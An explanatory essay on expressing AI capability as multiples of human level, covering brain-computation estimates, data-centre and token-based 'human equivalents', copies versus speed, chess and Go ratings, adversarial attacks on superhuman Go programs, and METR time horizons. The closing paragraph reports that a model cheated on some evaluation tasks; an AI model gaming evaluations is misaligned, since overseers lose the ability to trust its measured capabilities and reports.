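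Between the two ends of the axis, the multiples depend on where the baseline is set. Suppose two systems score 60 and 80 on a raw measure, and the target is 100. If the baseline is 50, their scores on the axis are 0.2 and 0.6, and the second system seems three times as good. If the baseline is 40, their scores are 0.33 and 0.67, and it seems twice as good. Kardashev didn't have this problem because energy has a natural zero, so a civilisation that uses a thousand times as much energy as another does so in any units.

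## Counting human equivalents by computation, speed and copies

Computation, speed and number of copies all have a true zero, so "a thousand times as much" makes sense for each. To convert any of them into H, we need to know how much of it corresponds to one human. We also need to know how much a system gains from a thousandfold increase, because the gain is often far less than a thousandfold.

### How much a brain computes

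Researchers have estimated the brain's computing power since the 1950s, usually in operations per second, where an operation is a single step such as an addition. The usual unit in AI is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which counts arithmetic operations on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation.

One approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computation it needs to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina takes a million times 100 times ten, or a billion instructions a second. The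 brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

The result depends on whether "as large" refers to volume, which Moravec used, or to number of neurons. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, only a thousand times as many, so scaling by neurons would have given 10<sup>12</sup>. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had started from that number after comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits.

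In *When will computer hardware*, Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and treated the near-equal match as support. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If his estimate from the retina had been 10<sup>16</sup> instead, an efficiency of one in 3,000 would have explained the match just as well.

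The other main approach is to count events in the brain. Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he gave as 10<sup>17</sup>. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because many neurons seem to fire together just to make a signal stand out from the noise. He took Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> as the lower end.

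The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used both approaches, and his estimates mostly differed from one another. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects his figures along with many others. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In 2005 he got 10<sup>14</sup> by scaling up from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10<sup>15</sup> from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. For a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality, he estimated up to 10<sup>19</sup>, because he assumed a thousand calculations for every signal that crosses a synapse.

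Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks. He finds it plausible that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, and more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed, partly because of a physical limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't carry out more than about 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations a second.

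Carlsmith doesn't intend any of his figures as the computation "equivalent" to a brain. He compares his method to planning a brick bridge by looking at an old one over the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it is unclear what an "equivalent" number of bricks would mean. Likewise, 1H of computation could mean the least computation that does a human's tasks, the amount needed to do them the way a brain does, or the amount needed by a program that engineers could realistically find, and these amounts may be very different.

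Copying the brain's mechanism in detail could take far more computation than matching its performance. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible, the estimates were 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The lowest is for emulating the firing of individual neurons, and the highest also includes the chemistry inside them.

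### One data centre in H

Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, according to *AI data centers* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 the site would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI uses its peak performance as the unit for comparing data centres (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, so the whole site could reach about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

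The table divides this total by several estimates of one brain's computing power. The lowest comes from J. Storrs Hall's list of human equivalents, which the Foresight Institute republished. Hall used the power of a top desktop machine of 2007 because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing computers were powerful enough. The table treats all kinds of operation as equal, which is crude but matters little compared with the differences between the estimates.

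| Basis for one brain | Operations a second | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A desktop computer of 2007 is enough | 10<sup>11</sup> | 11 billion H |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 11 million H |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 million H |
| Counting signals between neurons | 10<sup>17</sup> | 11,000H |
| Emulating every neuron's firing | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,100H |
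| Emulating the cells' chemistry as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.0001H |

So the same building holds either more human equivalents than there are humans or a ten-thousandth of one human equivalent, depending on the estimate. Even Carlsmith's range of plausible values for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. A 1,000H computer is ten H100s at the lower end of that range and 100,000 at the upper end, as many as the largest AI data centre had in September 2024.

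Measuring electricity gives another answer. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 can supply its computing hardware with about 946 megawatts. That is enough for 47 million brains at 20 watts each. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it runs for Anthropic, is larger by this measure, with about 1,037 megawatts, or 52 million brains.

Even if everyone agreed on one estimate, it would measure only the hardware. In 1998, Bostrom calculated that the best supercomputers would reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that by October 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which made it a 2.6H machine by Moravec's estimate. Bostrom recorded this in a postscript, but added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer ran at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>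 FLOP/s, or 400H on Carlsmith's middle figure, but nobody had a program that would let it do one office worker's job.

Software can be hard to write even when it needs very little computing power. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

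People show the same gap between capacity and performance. Hall rates a human doing sums with pencil and paper at about a hundredth of an operation a second. If the brain can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, arithmetic by hand uses one part in 10<sup>17</sup> of its capacity. A 2007 desktop computer rated ten trillion H at arithmetic but zero H at most of what people do for a living.

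### Tokens as hours of thought

Once a system can do a human's job, we can count human equivalents more directly from its output than from its hardware. Language models produce text in tokens, so we can pick a number of tokens to represent an hour of human thinking, or one thought-hour. We then divide the tokens a group of computers produces in an hour by that number to get the number of people whose thinking it matches, at least in volume.

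In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sets the rate of human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He bases this on the pace of a person's internal monologue and calls it a rough order of magnitude. To estimate how many automated researchers an AI company might run in 2027, he starts with tens of millions of older A100 chips at about a dollar an hour each. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. Dividing by 6,000 gives the equivalent of about 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. He then halves this to 100 million because he reserves half the chips for experiments.

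Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, uses a different rate in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He counts a system as expert-level if each token it produces is as useful as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought. An hour of expert thought then equals 36,000 tokens, so Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would match 28 million people instead of 170 million.

Davidson's own calculation starts from the computer that trained the model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. If that lasted four months, the computer performed about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Running the model would take about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so the same computer could produce three million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per task, it could work on 300,000 tasks at once. It would not have enough memory for 300,000 separate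 copies of the model, but each copy can work on many tasks in parallel.

This calculation depends on the amount of training data and the length of training, but not on the size of the model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because the computer has to adjust the model's parameters as well as make a prediction. A computer that trains a model on ten trillion tokens in four months can therefore produce about 30 trillion tokens with it in the next four months.

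Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, but running the model would take only ten times as much, so the number of copies a company could run would grow tenfold with each generation. Two generations after GPT-4, a company could run tens of millions of copies. If the model were as good at AI research as the company's average researcher, its research workforce would grow from a few hundred people to the equivalent of tens of millions, or about 100,000-fold.

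By the same method, Colossus 2 would produce about 110 million tokens a second if it ran a model at 10% of its peak computing speed and the model needed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, as Davidson assumed for GPT-4. That is equivalent to the thinking of 11 million people at Davidson's rate, or 66 million at Aschenbrenner's. Both equivalents would be a tenth as large for a model that needed ten times as much computation per token.

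All these figures assume that the tokens are worth as much as the thinking they replace. A thought-hour measures only the amount of thinking, so it would be the same if the model wrote nonsense. Davidson includes quality in his definition, and excludes systems that reach expert results by combining many weaker AIs or by thinking for much longer than an expert would. The number of human equivalents then applies only to a system that meets this definition.

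For a real system, setting the rate from completed work would be safer. If a model uses 60,000 tokens to finish a job that takes a professional an hour, its thought-hour for that job is 60,000 tokens, and a count based on 6,000 would overstate the workforce tenfold. On another job, the same model might need only 600 tokens to do an hour's work. If it can't do a third job at all, no number of tokens makes a thought-hour, and a hundred million copies amount to 0H for that job.

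### Why copies can't replace speed

The total amount of thinking is the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so many combinations can give the same total. Davidson writes that ten million AIs at human speed could instead be a million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times human speed.

In practice, trading copies for speed reduces the total amount of thinking. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many tasks at once. Within a single task, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to produce them in order. The same hardware therefore produces more tokens by running many tasks slowly than by running a few quickly. Situational Awareness reports an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that an owner can replace k<sup>3</sup> copies with one copy that runs k<sup>2</sup> times as fast.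 If k is 10, a thousand copies become one copy at 100 times the speed, and the total amount of thinking falls by nine tenths.

Speeding up the copies reduces the total work they do, and this loss is easy to overlook. Aschenbrenner calculates that with k at about 5, his 100 million researchers could become a million working at 100 times human speed, which would mean no loss at all. He seems to have counted the 100 million as copies that already run at five times human speed, although he got the number by dividing the total tokens by what one human produces. At five times human speed, 20 million copies would produce the same tokens. Steinhardt's formula turns these into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which together do the thinking of 20 million people.

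Still, a system that does less total thinking per hour may be more useful. A thousand copies of the mathematician in the opening section needed about two years to prove her ten-year theorem, because a fifth of the work had to be done in sequence. One copy running at 100 times her speed does a tenth as much thinking per hour as the thousand copies, but finishes in 37 days.

Computer scientists know the limit on copies as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job is sequential and N workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

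1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The speedup never exceeds 1/s, however large N becomes. For the theorem, s is 0.2, so no number of copies can finish it more than five times as fast as one copy could. Adding copies can make a job a thousand times faster only if less than a thousandth of it is sequential. A fast mind with enough memory can imitate a thousand slower ones by working on each of their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't true.

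Bostrom expected AI to gain speed from faster hardware, with no change to its software. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after 18 months and reach about 1,000H in speed after ten doublings, or 15 years. But he also noted in 2000 that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism, not dramatically faster processors. When new hardware comes mainly as more chips, its owner can easily run more copies of the AI, but getting more speed instead takes extra resources.

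### Diminishing returns to copies

Workers also make each other less productive. Two researchers may have the same idea, spend a week explaining their results to each other, or wait for the same equipment. Economists often model these losses by assuming that the output of N equal workers grows as N<sup>λ</sup>, where the exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. A thousand workers produce a thousand times as much as one if λ is 1, and no more than one if λ is 0.

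| λ | Output of 1,000 copies, relative to one | Copies needed for 1,000 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 126 | About 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 million |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 billion |

If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so a thousand copies count as 1,000H by headcount but only about 32H by output. Producing 1,000H of output would take a million copies. Davidson's 100,000-fold increase in the research workforce would multiply output by about 316.

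Extra speed avoids this loss, provided that the system doesn't have to wait for anything external, such as an experiment. Output is then proportional to speed times N<sup>λ</sup>. With λ at 0.5, a thousand copies at human speed produce 32 times as much as one person, a hundred copies at ten times human speed produce 100 times as much, and one copy at a thousand times human speed produces 1,000 times as much, even though all three do a thousand hours of thinking per hour.

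Steinhardt's exchange, which replaces every k<sup>3</sup> copies with one that is k<sup>2</sup> times as fast, multiplies output by k<sup>2 − 3λ</sup>, so it increases output whenever λ is below two thirds. With λ at 0.5 and k at 10, a thousand copies produce 32 times one person's output, while the single fast copy that replaces them produces 100 times one person's output. With λ at 0.7, the exchange reduces output from 126 to 100 times one person's.

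Much therefore depends on λ, which is hard to measure. The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, although the pace of doubling stayed about the same.

It would be wrong to conclude that λ is close to zero because 18 times the effort gave the same rate of progress. The researchers of the 1970s had easier problems left to solve. A common model separates the two effects:

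growth rate of technology = constant × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β (beta) is how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Chip density rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while S rose 18-fold. For growth to have stayed constant, 18<sup>λ</sup> must equal 1,000,000<sup>β</sup>, which makes β about a fifth of λ. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits this history, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be a thousand times as fast with the first pair and only 32 times as fast with the second. Because both pairs fit decades of steady growth, we would need to see what happens when research effort changes abruptly to tell which is right.

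Aschenbrenner expects enormous numbers of AI workers, but his forecast implies far less than a proportional gain. He thinks that a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast, and calls this conservative. If N<sup>λ</sup> is 10 when N is a million, λ is one sixth, and a thousand copies would produce about three times as much as one. He attributes most of the loss to the limited supply of computers for experiments, so one sixth isn't an estimate of how badly the copies would work together.

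Situational Awareness also reports an objection from James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's. At least tens of thousands of academics do research on machine learning, while a leading company has a few hundred researchers. Bradbury asks why the academics don't contribute more to the companies' advances if extra effort speeds up progress so much. The challenge is fair, but the comparison doesn't isolate λ, because academics mostly lack the companies' computers and can't see their unpublished results. Adding a thousand academics is therefore different from adding a thousand researchers inside the company.

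### Whether AI copies would work together better

Figures from human research may be too pessimistic for AI, since people are slow to train and bad at sharing what they know. A company that hires a thousand researchers has to train each of them, but it could train one AI system and copy it, as Aschenbrenner argues. The copies would not compete for promotion, and they might share context directly, perhaps even the internal states that a model computes before it produces words.

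Bostrom made a similar argument in 1998. If one AI became eminent in a field, others could load its program or its learned parameters and immediately perform at the same level. He concluded that the achievements of artificial minds add up in a way that human achievements mostly don't. Moravec saw the same advantage in robots, since a factory could train one large system and give each robot a copy of what it had learned.

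The main benefit of this advantage is that each copy doesn't have to be trained separately. A thousand copies with an expert's skills still have to divide up a problem. Direct sharing should help with that, but each copy has more to read as the group grows. If each of a thousand copies writes 100 tokens a minute and reads everything the others write, each has to read about 100,000 tokens for every 100 it writes. Doubling the number of copies doubles what each one reads and quadruples the total. Models can read faster than they write, but at some point the copies have to decide what is worth passing on and to whom, as human organisations do.

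Copies of one model are also more likely than people with different training to make the same mistakes. Suppose a thousand copies each estimate how well a new chip design will perform, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. The average of their estimates is then only about as accurate as the average of ten independent estimates, and a million copies would do hardly any better.

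## What games show about systems above the best humans

Machines have been better than every human at chess for about 20 years and at Go for almost ten. Both games also have established ways to measure how much better one player is than another, so a multiple of human level should make sense for them if it makes sense for anything.

### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The ratings predict results. If one player is rated d points above another, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, the stronger player's expected score per game is

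1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Two players with equal ratings each expect to score half a point per game. A player with a 400-point lead expects about 0.91 points (10/11), which is odds of 10 to 1. The odds rise to 100 to 1 with an 800-point lead and 1,000 to 1 with a 1,200-point lead. We could therefore define a 1,000H chess player as one rated 1,200 points above the reference human.

We can't divide the ratings themselves, because Elo, like temperature in Celsius, is an interval scale. Only the differences matter.

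Magnus Carlsen is the top-rated human chess player, at 2804 in December 2026 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). The chess program Stockfish is among the strongest in the world, but its rating depends on who measures it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 two ratings from the same group of volunteer testers, one for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and one for Chess324, a variant with 324 starting positions. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates it under three sets of test conditions.

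| Rating list | Stockfish 18 | Lead over Carlsen | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index, lowest | 3553 | 749 | 75 to 1 |
| Computer Chess Index, highest | 3665 | 861 | 142 to 1 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | 3829 | 1,025 | 365 to 1 |
| CCRL, Fischer random | 4093 | 1,289 | 1,670 to 1 |

With Carlsen as 1H, Stockfish is anywhere from 75H to 1,670H. None of these figures is reliable, because Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's ratings come from games against other programs. Stockfish's developers explain that results give only the difference between two players, so each pool of players needs a reference point, and ratings from pools with different reference points can't be compared. To connect the pools, a human would have to play Stockfish until he had at least a few draws and wins. At odds of 365 to 1, Carlsen could expect one draw in about 183 games.

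Even perfectly measured odds would depend on what counts as one contest. If no games are drawn, a player with odds of 10 to 1 in a single game has odds of 42 to 1 in a best-of-three match, so the same player is rated 10H or 42H depending on whether the contest is a game or a match.

### What more thinking time buys

The gap can also be expressed as the amount of computation needed to close it. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes matches between copies of the program with different amounts of time. In games of about a minute a side, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. In ten-second games, the same increase added about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. Programmers have long used a rule of thumb of 50 to 70 points per doubling, which *Elo versus speed*, a forum post with its own measurements, traces to a 1991 book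 by David Levy and Monty Newborn.

Ten doublings multiply thinking time by about 1,000. At 73 rating points per doubling, they would add about 730 points, or odds of about 65 to 1. If H refers to odds, a thousandfold increase in computation would therefore turn a 1H player into a 65H player. The real gain would probably be smaller, since each doubling adds less as the program gets more time.

Testers can also measure a multiple that doesn't depend on odds by giving the weaker program extra time until the match is even. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. Both multiples are sound, but each applies only to games of that length.

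In 2020, Stockfish's developers applied the same idea to people. They estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours for the first 40 moves, the program would have about seven seconds. This is the closest thing in chess to a literal 1,000H, although the developers cited no matches to support their estimate. Later versions are considerably stronger, so their multiples should be higher.

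People and programs benefit differently from extra time, so which is stronger can depend on how long they have. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that a champion given 2,000 hours, a thousand times as long, could match Stockfish given two hours. In 1994, the program Chess Genius knocked Garry Kasparov, then a world champion, out of a rapid tournament. Two years later, Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in a match of full-length games. At that point, machines were above 1H only in fast games.

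Counting the positions each program examines gives another multiple. Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to search 49 half-moves ahead. But Stockfish 17 reaches that depth by discarding most possible moves early, so the two searches don't find the same things, and the ratio is a poor measure of how much better Stockfish 17 plays.

### Handicap matches

Long before computers, strong players made games against weaker opponents even by starting without a pawn or a piece. In 2007, the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won 5½–2½. In 2016, another program, Komodo, beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ in four games. Its handicaps included starting without a pawn, giving up a rook for a knight, and allowing Nakamura extra opening moves. More recently, developers of Leela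 Chess Zero have trained versions to play without a knight, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

These results give a better sense of the gap than a rating of 3829 does, but they don't give a multiple. A knight is traditionally worth three pawns, but a program that can give up a knight is not three times as good as one that can give up a pawn. The value of a handicap also depends on who is playing. An extra pawn hardly helps a beginner, whereas a top program can turn a small advantage into a win against another top program. Stockfish's developers no longer tie its evaluations closely to material, and now define a one-"pawn" advantage as one that gives the program a 50% chance of winning against itself.

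The specially trained versions of Leela suggest that the size of the handicap a program can give depends partly on how well it exploits human mistakes, which is a different skill from playing the best move. A program that assumes perfect replies evaluates most positions as lost when it starts without a knight, so it has little basis for choosing between them. One trained to play with this handicap can look for positions where a person is likely to make a mistake.

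Go has a more regular handicap system. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game, and each stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. Players can therefore add up differences in strength, but they still can't say that one player is twice as good as another. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. By comparison, a beginner at 30 kyu is 36 ranks below a strong amateur at 7 dan.

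### Kasparov against the World

If H counted people, enough weaker players should be able to match one stronger player. In 1999, Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. He won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky cites the game in *New report*, an outline of his work on the intelligence explosion, when discussing how inefficiently human problem-solving seems to grow with population.

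Kasparov's rating of 2851 implies odds of about 2,400 to 1 against an average club player rated 1500. If these multiples could be added together, 50,000 average players would have been worth about 20 Kasparovs, but they lost to him.

The game was still hard for Kasparov, who said that he had put more effort into it than into any other. The World played far better than its typical member could have, but we can't tell how much the number of players alone contributed, because several strong young players advised the team, many members used chess programs, and voters could favour the best-explained move over the best one. Kasparov could also read the team's public discussions. A single game under these conditions is weak evidence about how a thousand equal players would do.

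One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a better experiment, in which teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would play many games to establish a rating for each team. Others in the discussion suspected that small teams would do fairly well and that very large ones would waste most of their effort. A player who joins a team of 5,000 will probably spend most of their time on moves that someone else has already considered.

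Programs divide the work much better. To play as well as a single thread, Stockfish running on 64 processor threads must examine about twice as many positions in total. The 64 threads are therefore equivalent to one thread running 32 times as fast, a parallel exponent of about 0.83. But a 32-fold speedup is only five doublings, and at 73 points per doubling the 64 threads gain about 365 points, or odds of roughly 8 to 1. Nearly all of the gap between 64 times the hardware and 8-to-1 odds comes from the limited value of extra computation in chess, and little of it from inefficiency in dividing the work.

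### How wide the human range is

The history of games suggests that "human level" is a wide range, not the fairly narrow target that a multiple of it implies. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record, which Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. This gap of 2,082 points is larger than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen on any of the rating lists. In odds, the best human is about 160,000 times a beginner. If an average player rated 1500 is 1H, Carlsen at his peak was about 2,900H, and chess has long had human players at the level of a "1,000H system".

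Programs took decades to cross the range of human performance in Go and draughts (checkers). The dates for Go come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for draughts come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
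| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |

The early dates are uncertain because the first programs rarely played rated games. The later dates depend on what counts as passing the best human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list. Some tasks took less time. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images.

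These findings conflict with Yudkowsky's argument that forecasters wrongly imagine the mouse, the chimpanzee, the average person and Einstein as evenly spaced steps in intelligence. He says human brains are almost identical compared with the differences between species, so an AI that took years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from the average person to Einstein in a day. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander says he found this convincing until he saw Grace's data.

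Alexander considers several explanations for why the gap between average people and geniuses is so large compared with the gap between people and mice. Grace suggests that harmful mutations make people differ widely. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but this tells us little about how hard the machine was to build. Alexander doubts that mutations are enough to explain the gap. A second possibility is that brains evolved for other purposes and run chess inefficiently, like a calculator built inside the video game Minecraft on a powerful computer. Good players may use more of the brain's computing power. But driving draws on abilities that evolution did shape, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, and self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

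Alexander also suggests that programs may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, which would keep their overall results within the human range for a long time. Another explanation he offers is that the human range may be immense, with an average person as far below Einstein as a mouse is below an average person. He finds this explanation shocking but can't think of a better one.

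One reader offered a simpler explanation, at least for chess. Early programs searched through sequences of moves, so, as in a search for a proof, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady growth in depth. The figures roughly fit. At 73 points per doubling, the 2,102 points that programs gained between 1957 and 2006 would take about 29 doublings, or one every 20 months, close to the pace at which computers improved. The match is partly luck, since programmers also found better methods and a doubling did not always add 73 points. But if the explanation is right, the decades that programs spent inside the human range reflect how much computing power search needs in chess, and a different method could cross the range faster.

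The programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. By AI Impacts' figures, the best rating rose by about 43 points a year before 2006 and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3558.

### When perfect play ends the scale

Any careful adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so the strongest possible mind is no better than 1H. Draughts has a similar limit. In 2007 researchers proved that either side can force a draw from the starting position. The champion Marion Tinsley drew all six of his games against the program Chinook in 1994 before illness forced him to withdraw. If he had played a whole match without a losing mistake, even a perfect opponent could only have tied it.

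Chess is too complicated to solve in this way, but top programs already draw almost all their games against one another from balanced openings. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner won more than nine times as many games as the loser, but because of the draws, its lead was only about 60 Elo points. In a 2016 forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, one participant estimated that the program Komodo would stop improving with extra time at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, because every game against itself would end in a draw.

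To keep differences between programs measurable, testers start games from positions that favour one side, and each program plays both sides. Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points from such positions in one-minute games, but by only 72 from more balanced ones. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points for the latest version, Stockfish 19, so the scale can still register improvement, partly because of the openings they choose.

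Even a program that never makes a losing move could get better at setting traps for opponents who make mistakes. AI Impacts notes that solving draughts did not end this kind of progress. A higher multiple of human level might therefore be possible against people even when it is impossible against a perfect opponent.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Go programs have clearly broken this rule.

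KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any professional. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to find its weaknesses. As they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat this program, even though its win rate would put it at least 600 points above KataGo by the Elo formula.

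The attacking program won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save its stones, a mistake that a competent amateur would avoid. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

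Chess programs have blind spots too. Stockfish discards so many moves that it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a slower, exhaustive search would find. Such mistakes barely affect a rating if ordinary opponents rarely provoke them. An average over typical games therefore doesn't measure how badly a program will do against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested that defence, as well as repeatedly training the program against new attackers and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring of stones.

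## What tests of real work show across domains

Most work, such as accounting or software engineering, has no opponent, so researchers can't compare AI systems with people by wins and losses. Instead, they have tried measuring how long a person needs for a task, how many people it would take to do as well as the AI system, and what share of people would do worse.

### Task length as a ruler

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability in time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its metric, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the system takes.

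*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a quality tester took.

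METR then gives the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, to an AI agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. A simple way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when t equals h, and 80% when (t/h)<sup>β</sup> is a quarter. If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could make the result wrong.

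In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

The longest time horizons are now too uncertain to use. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) calculated three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

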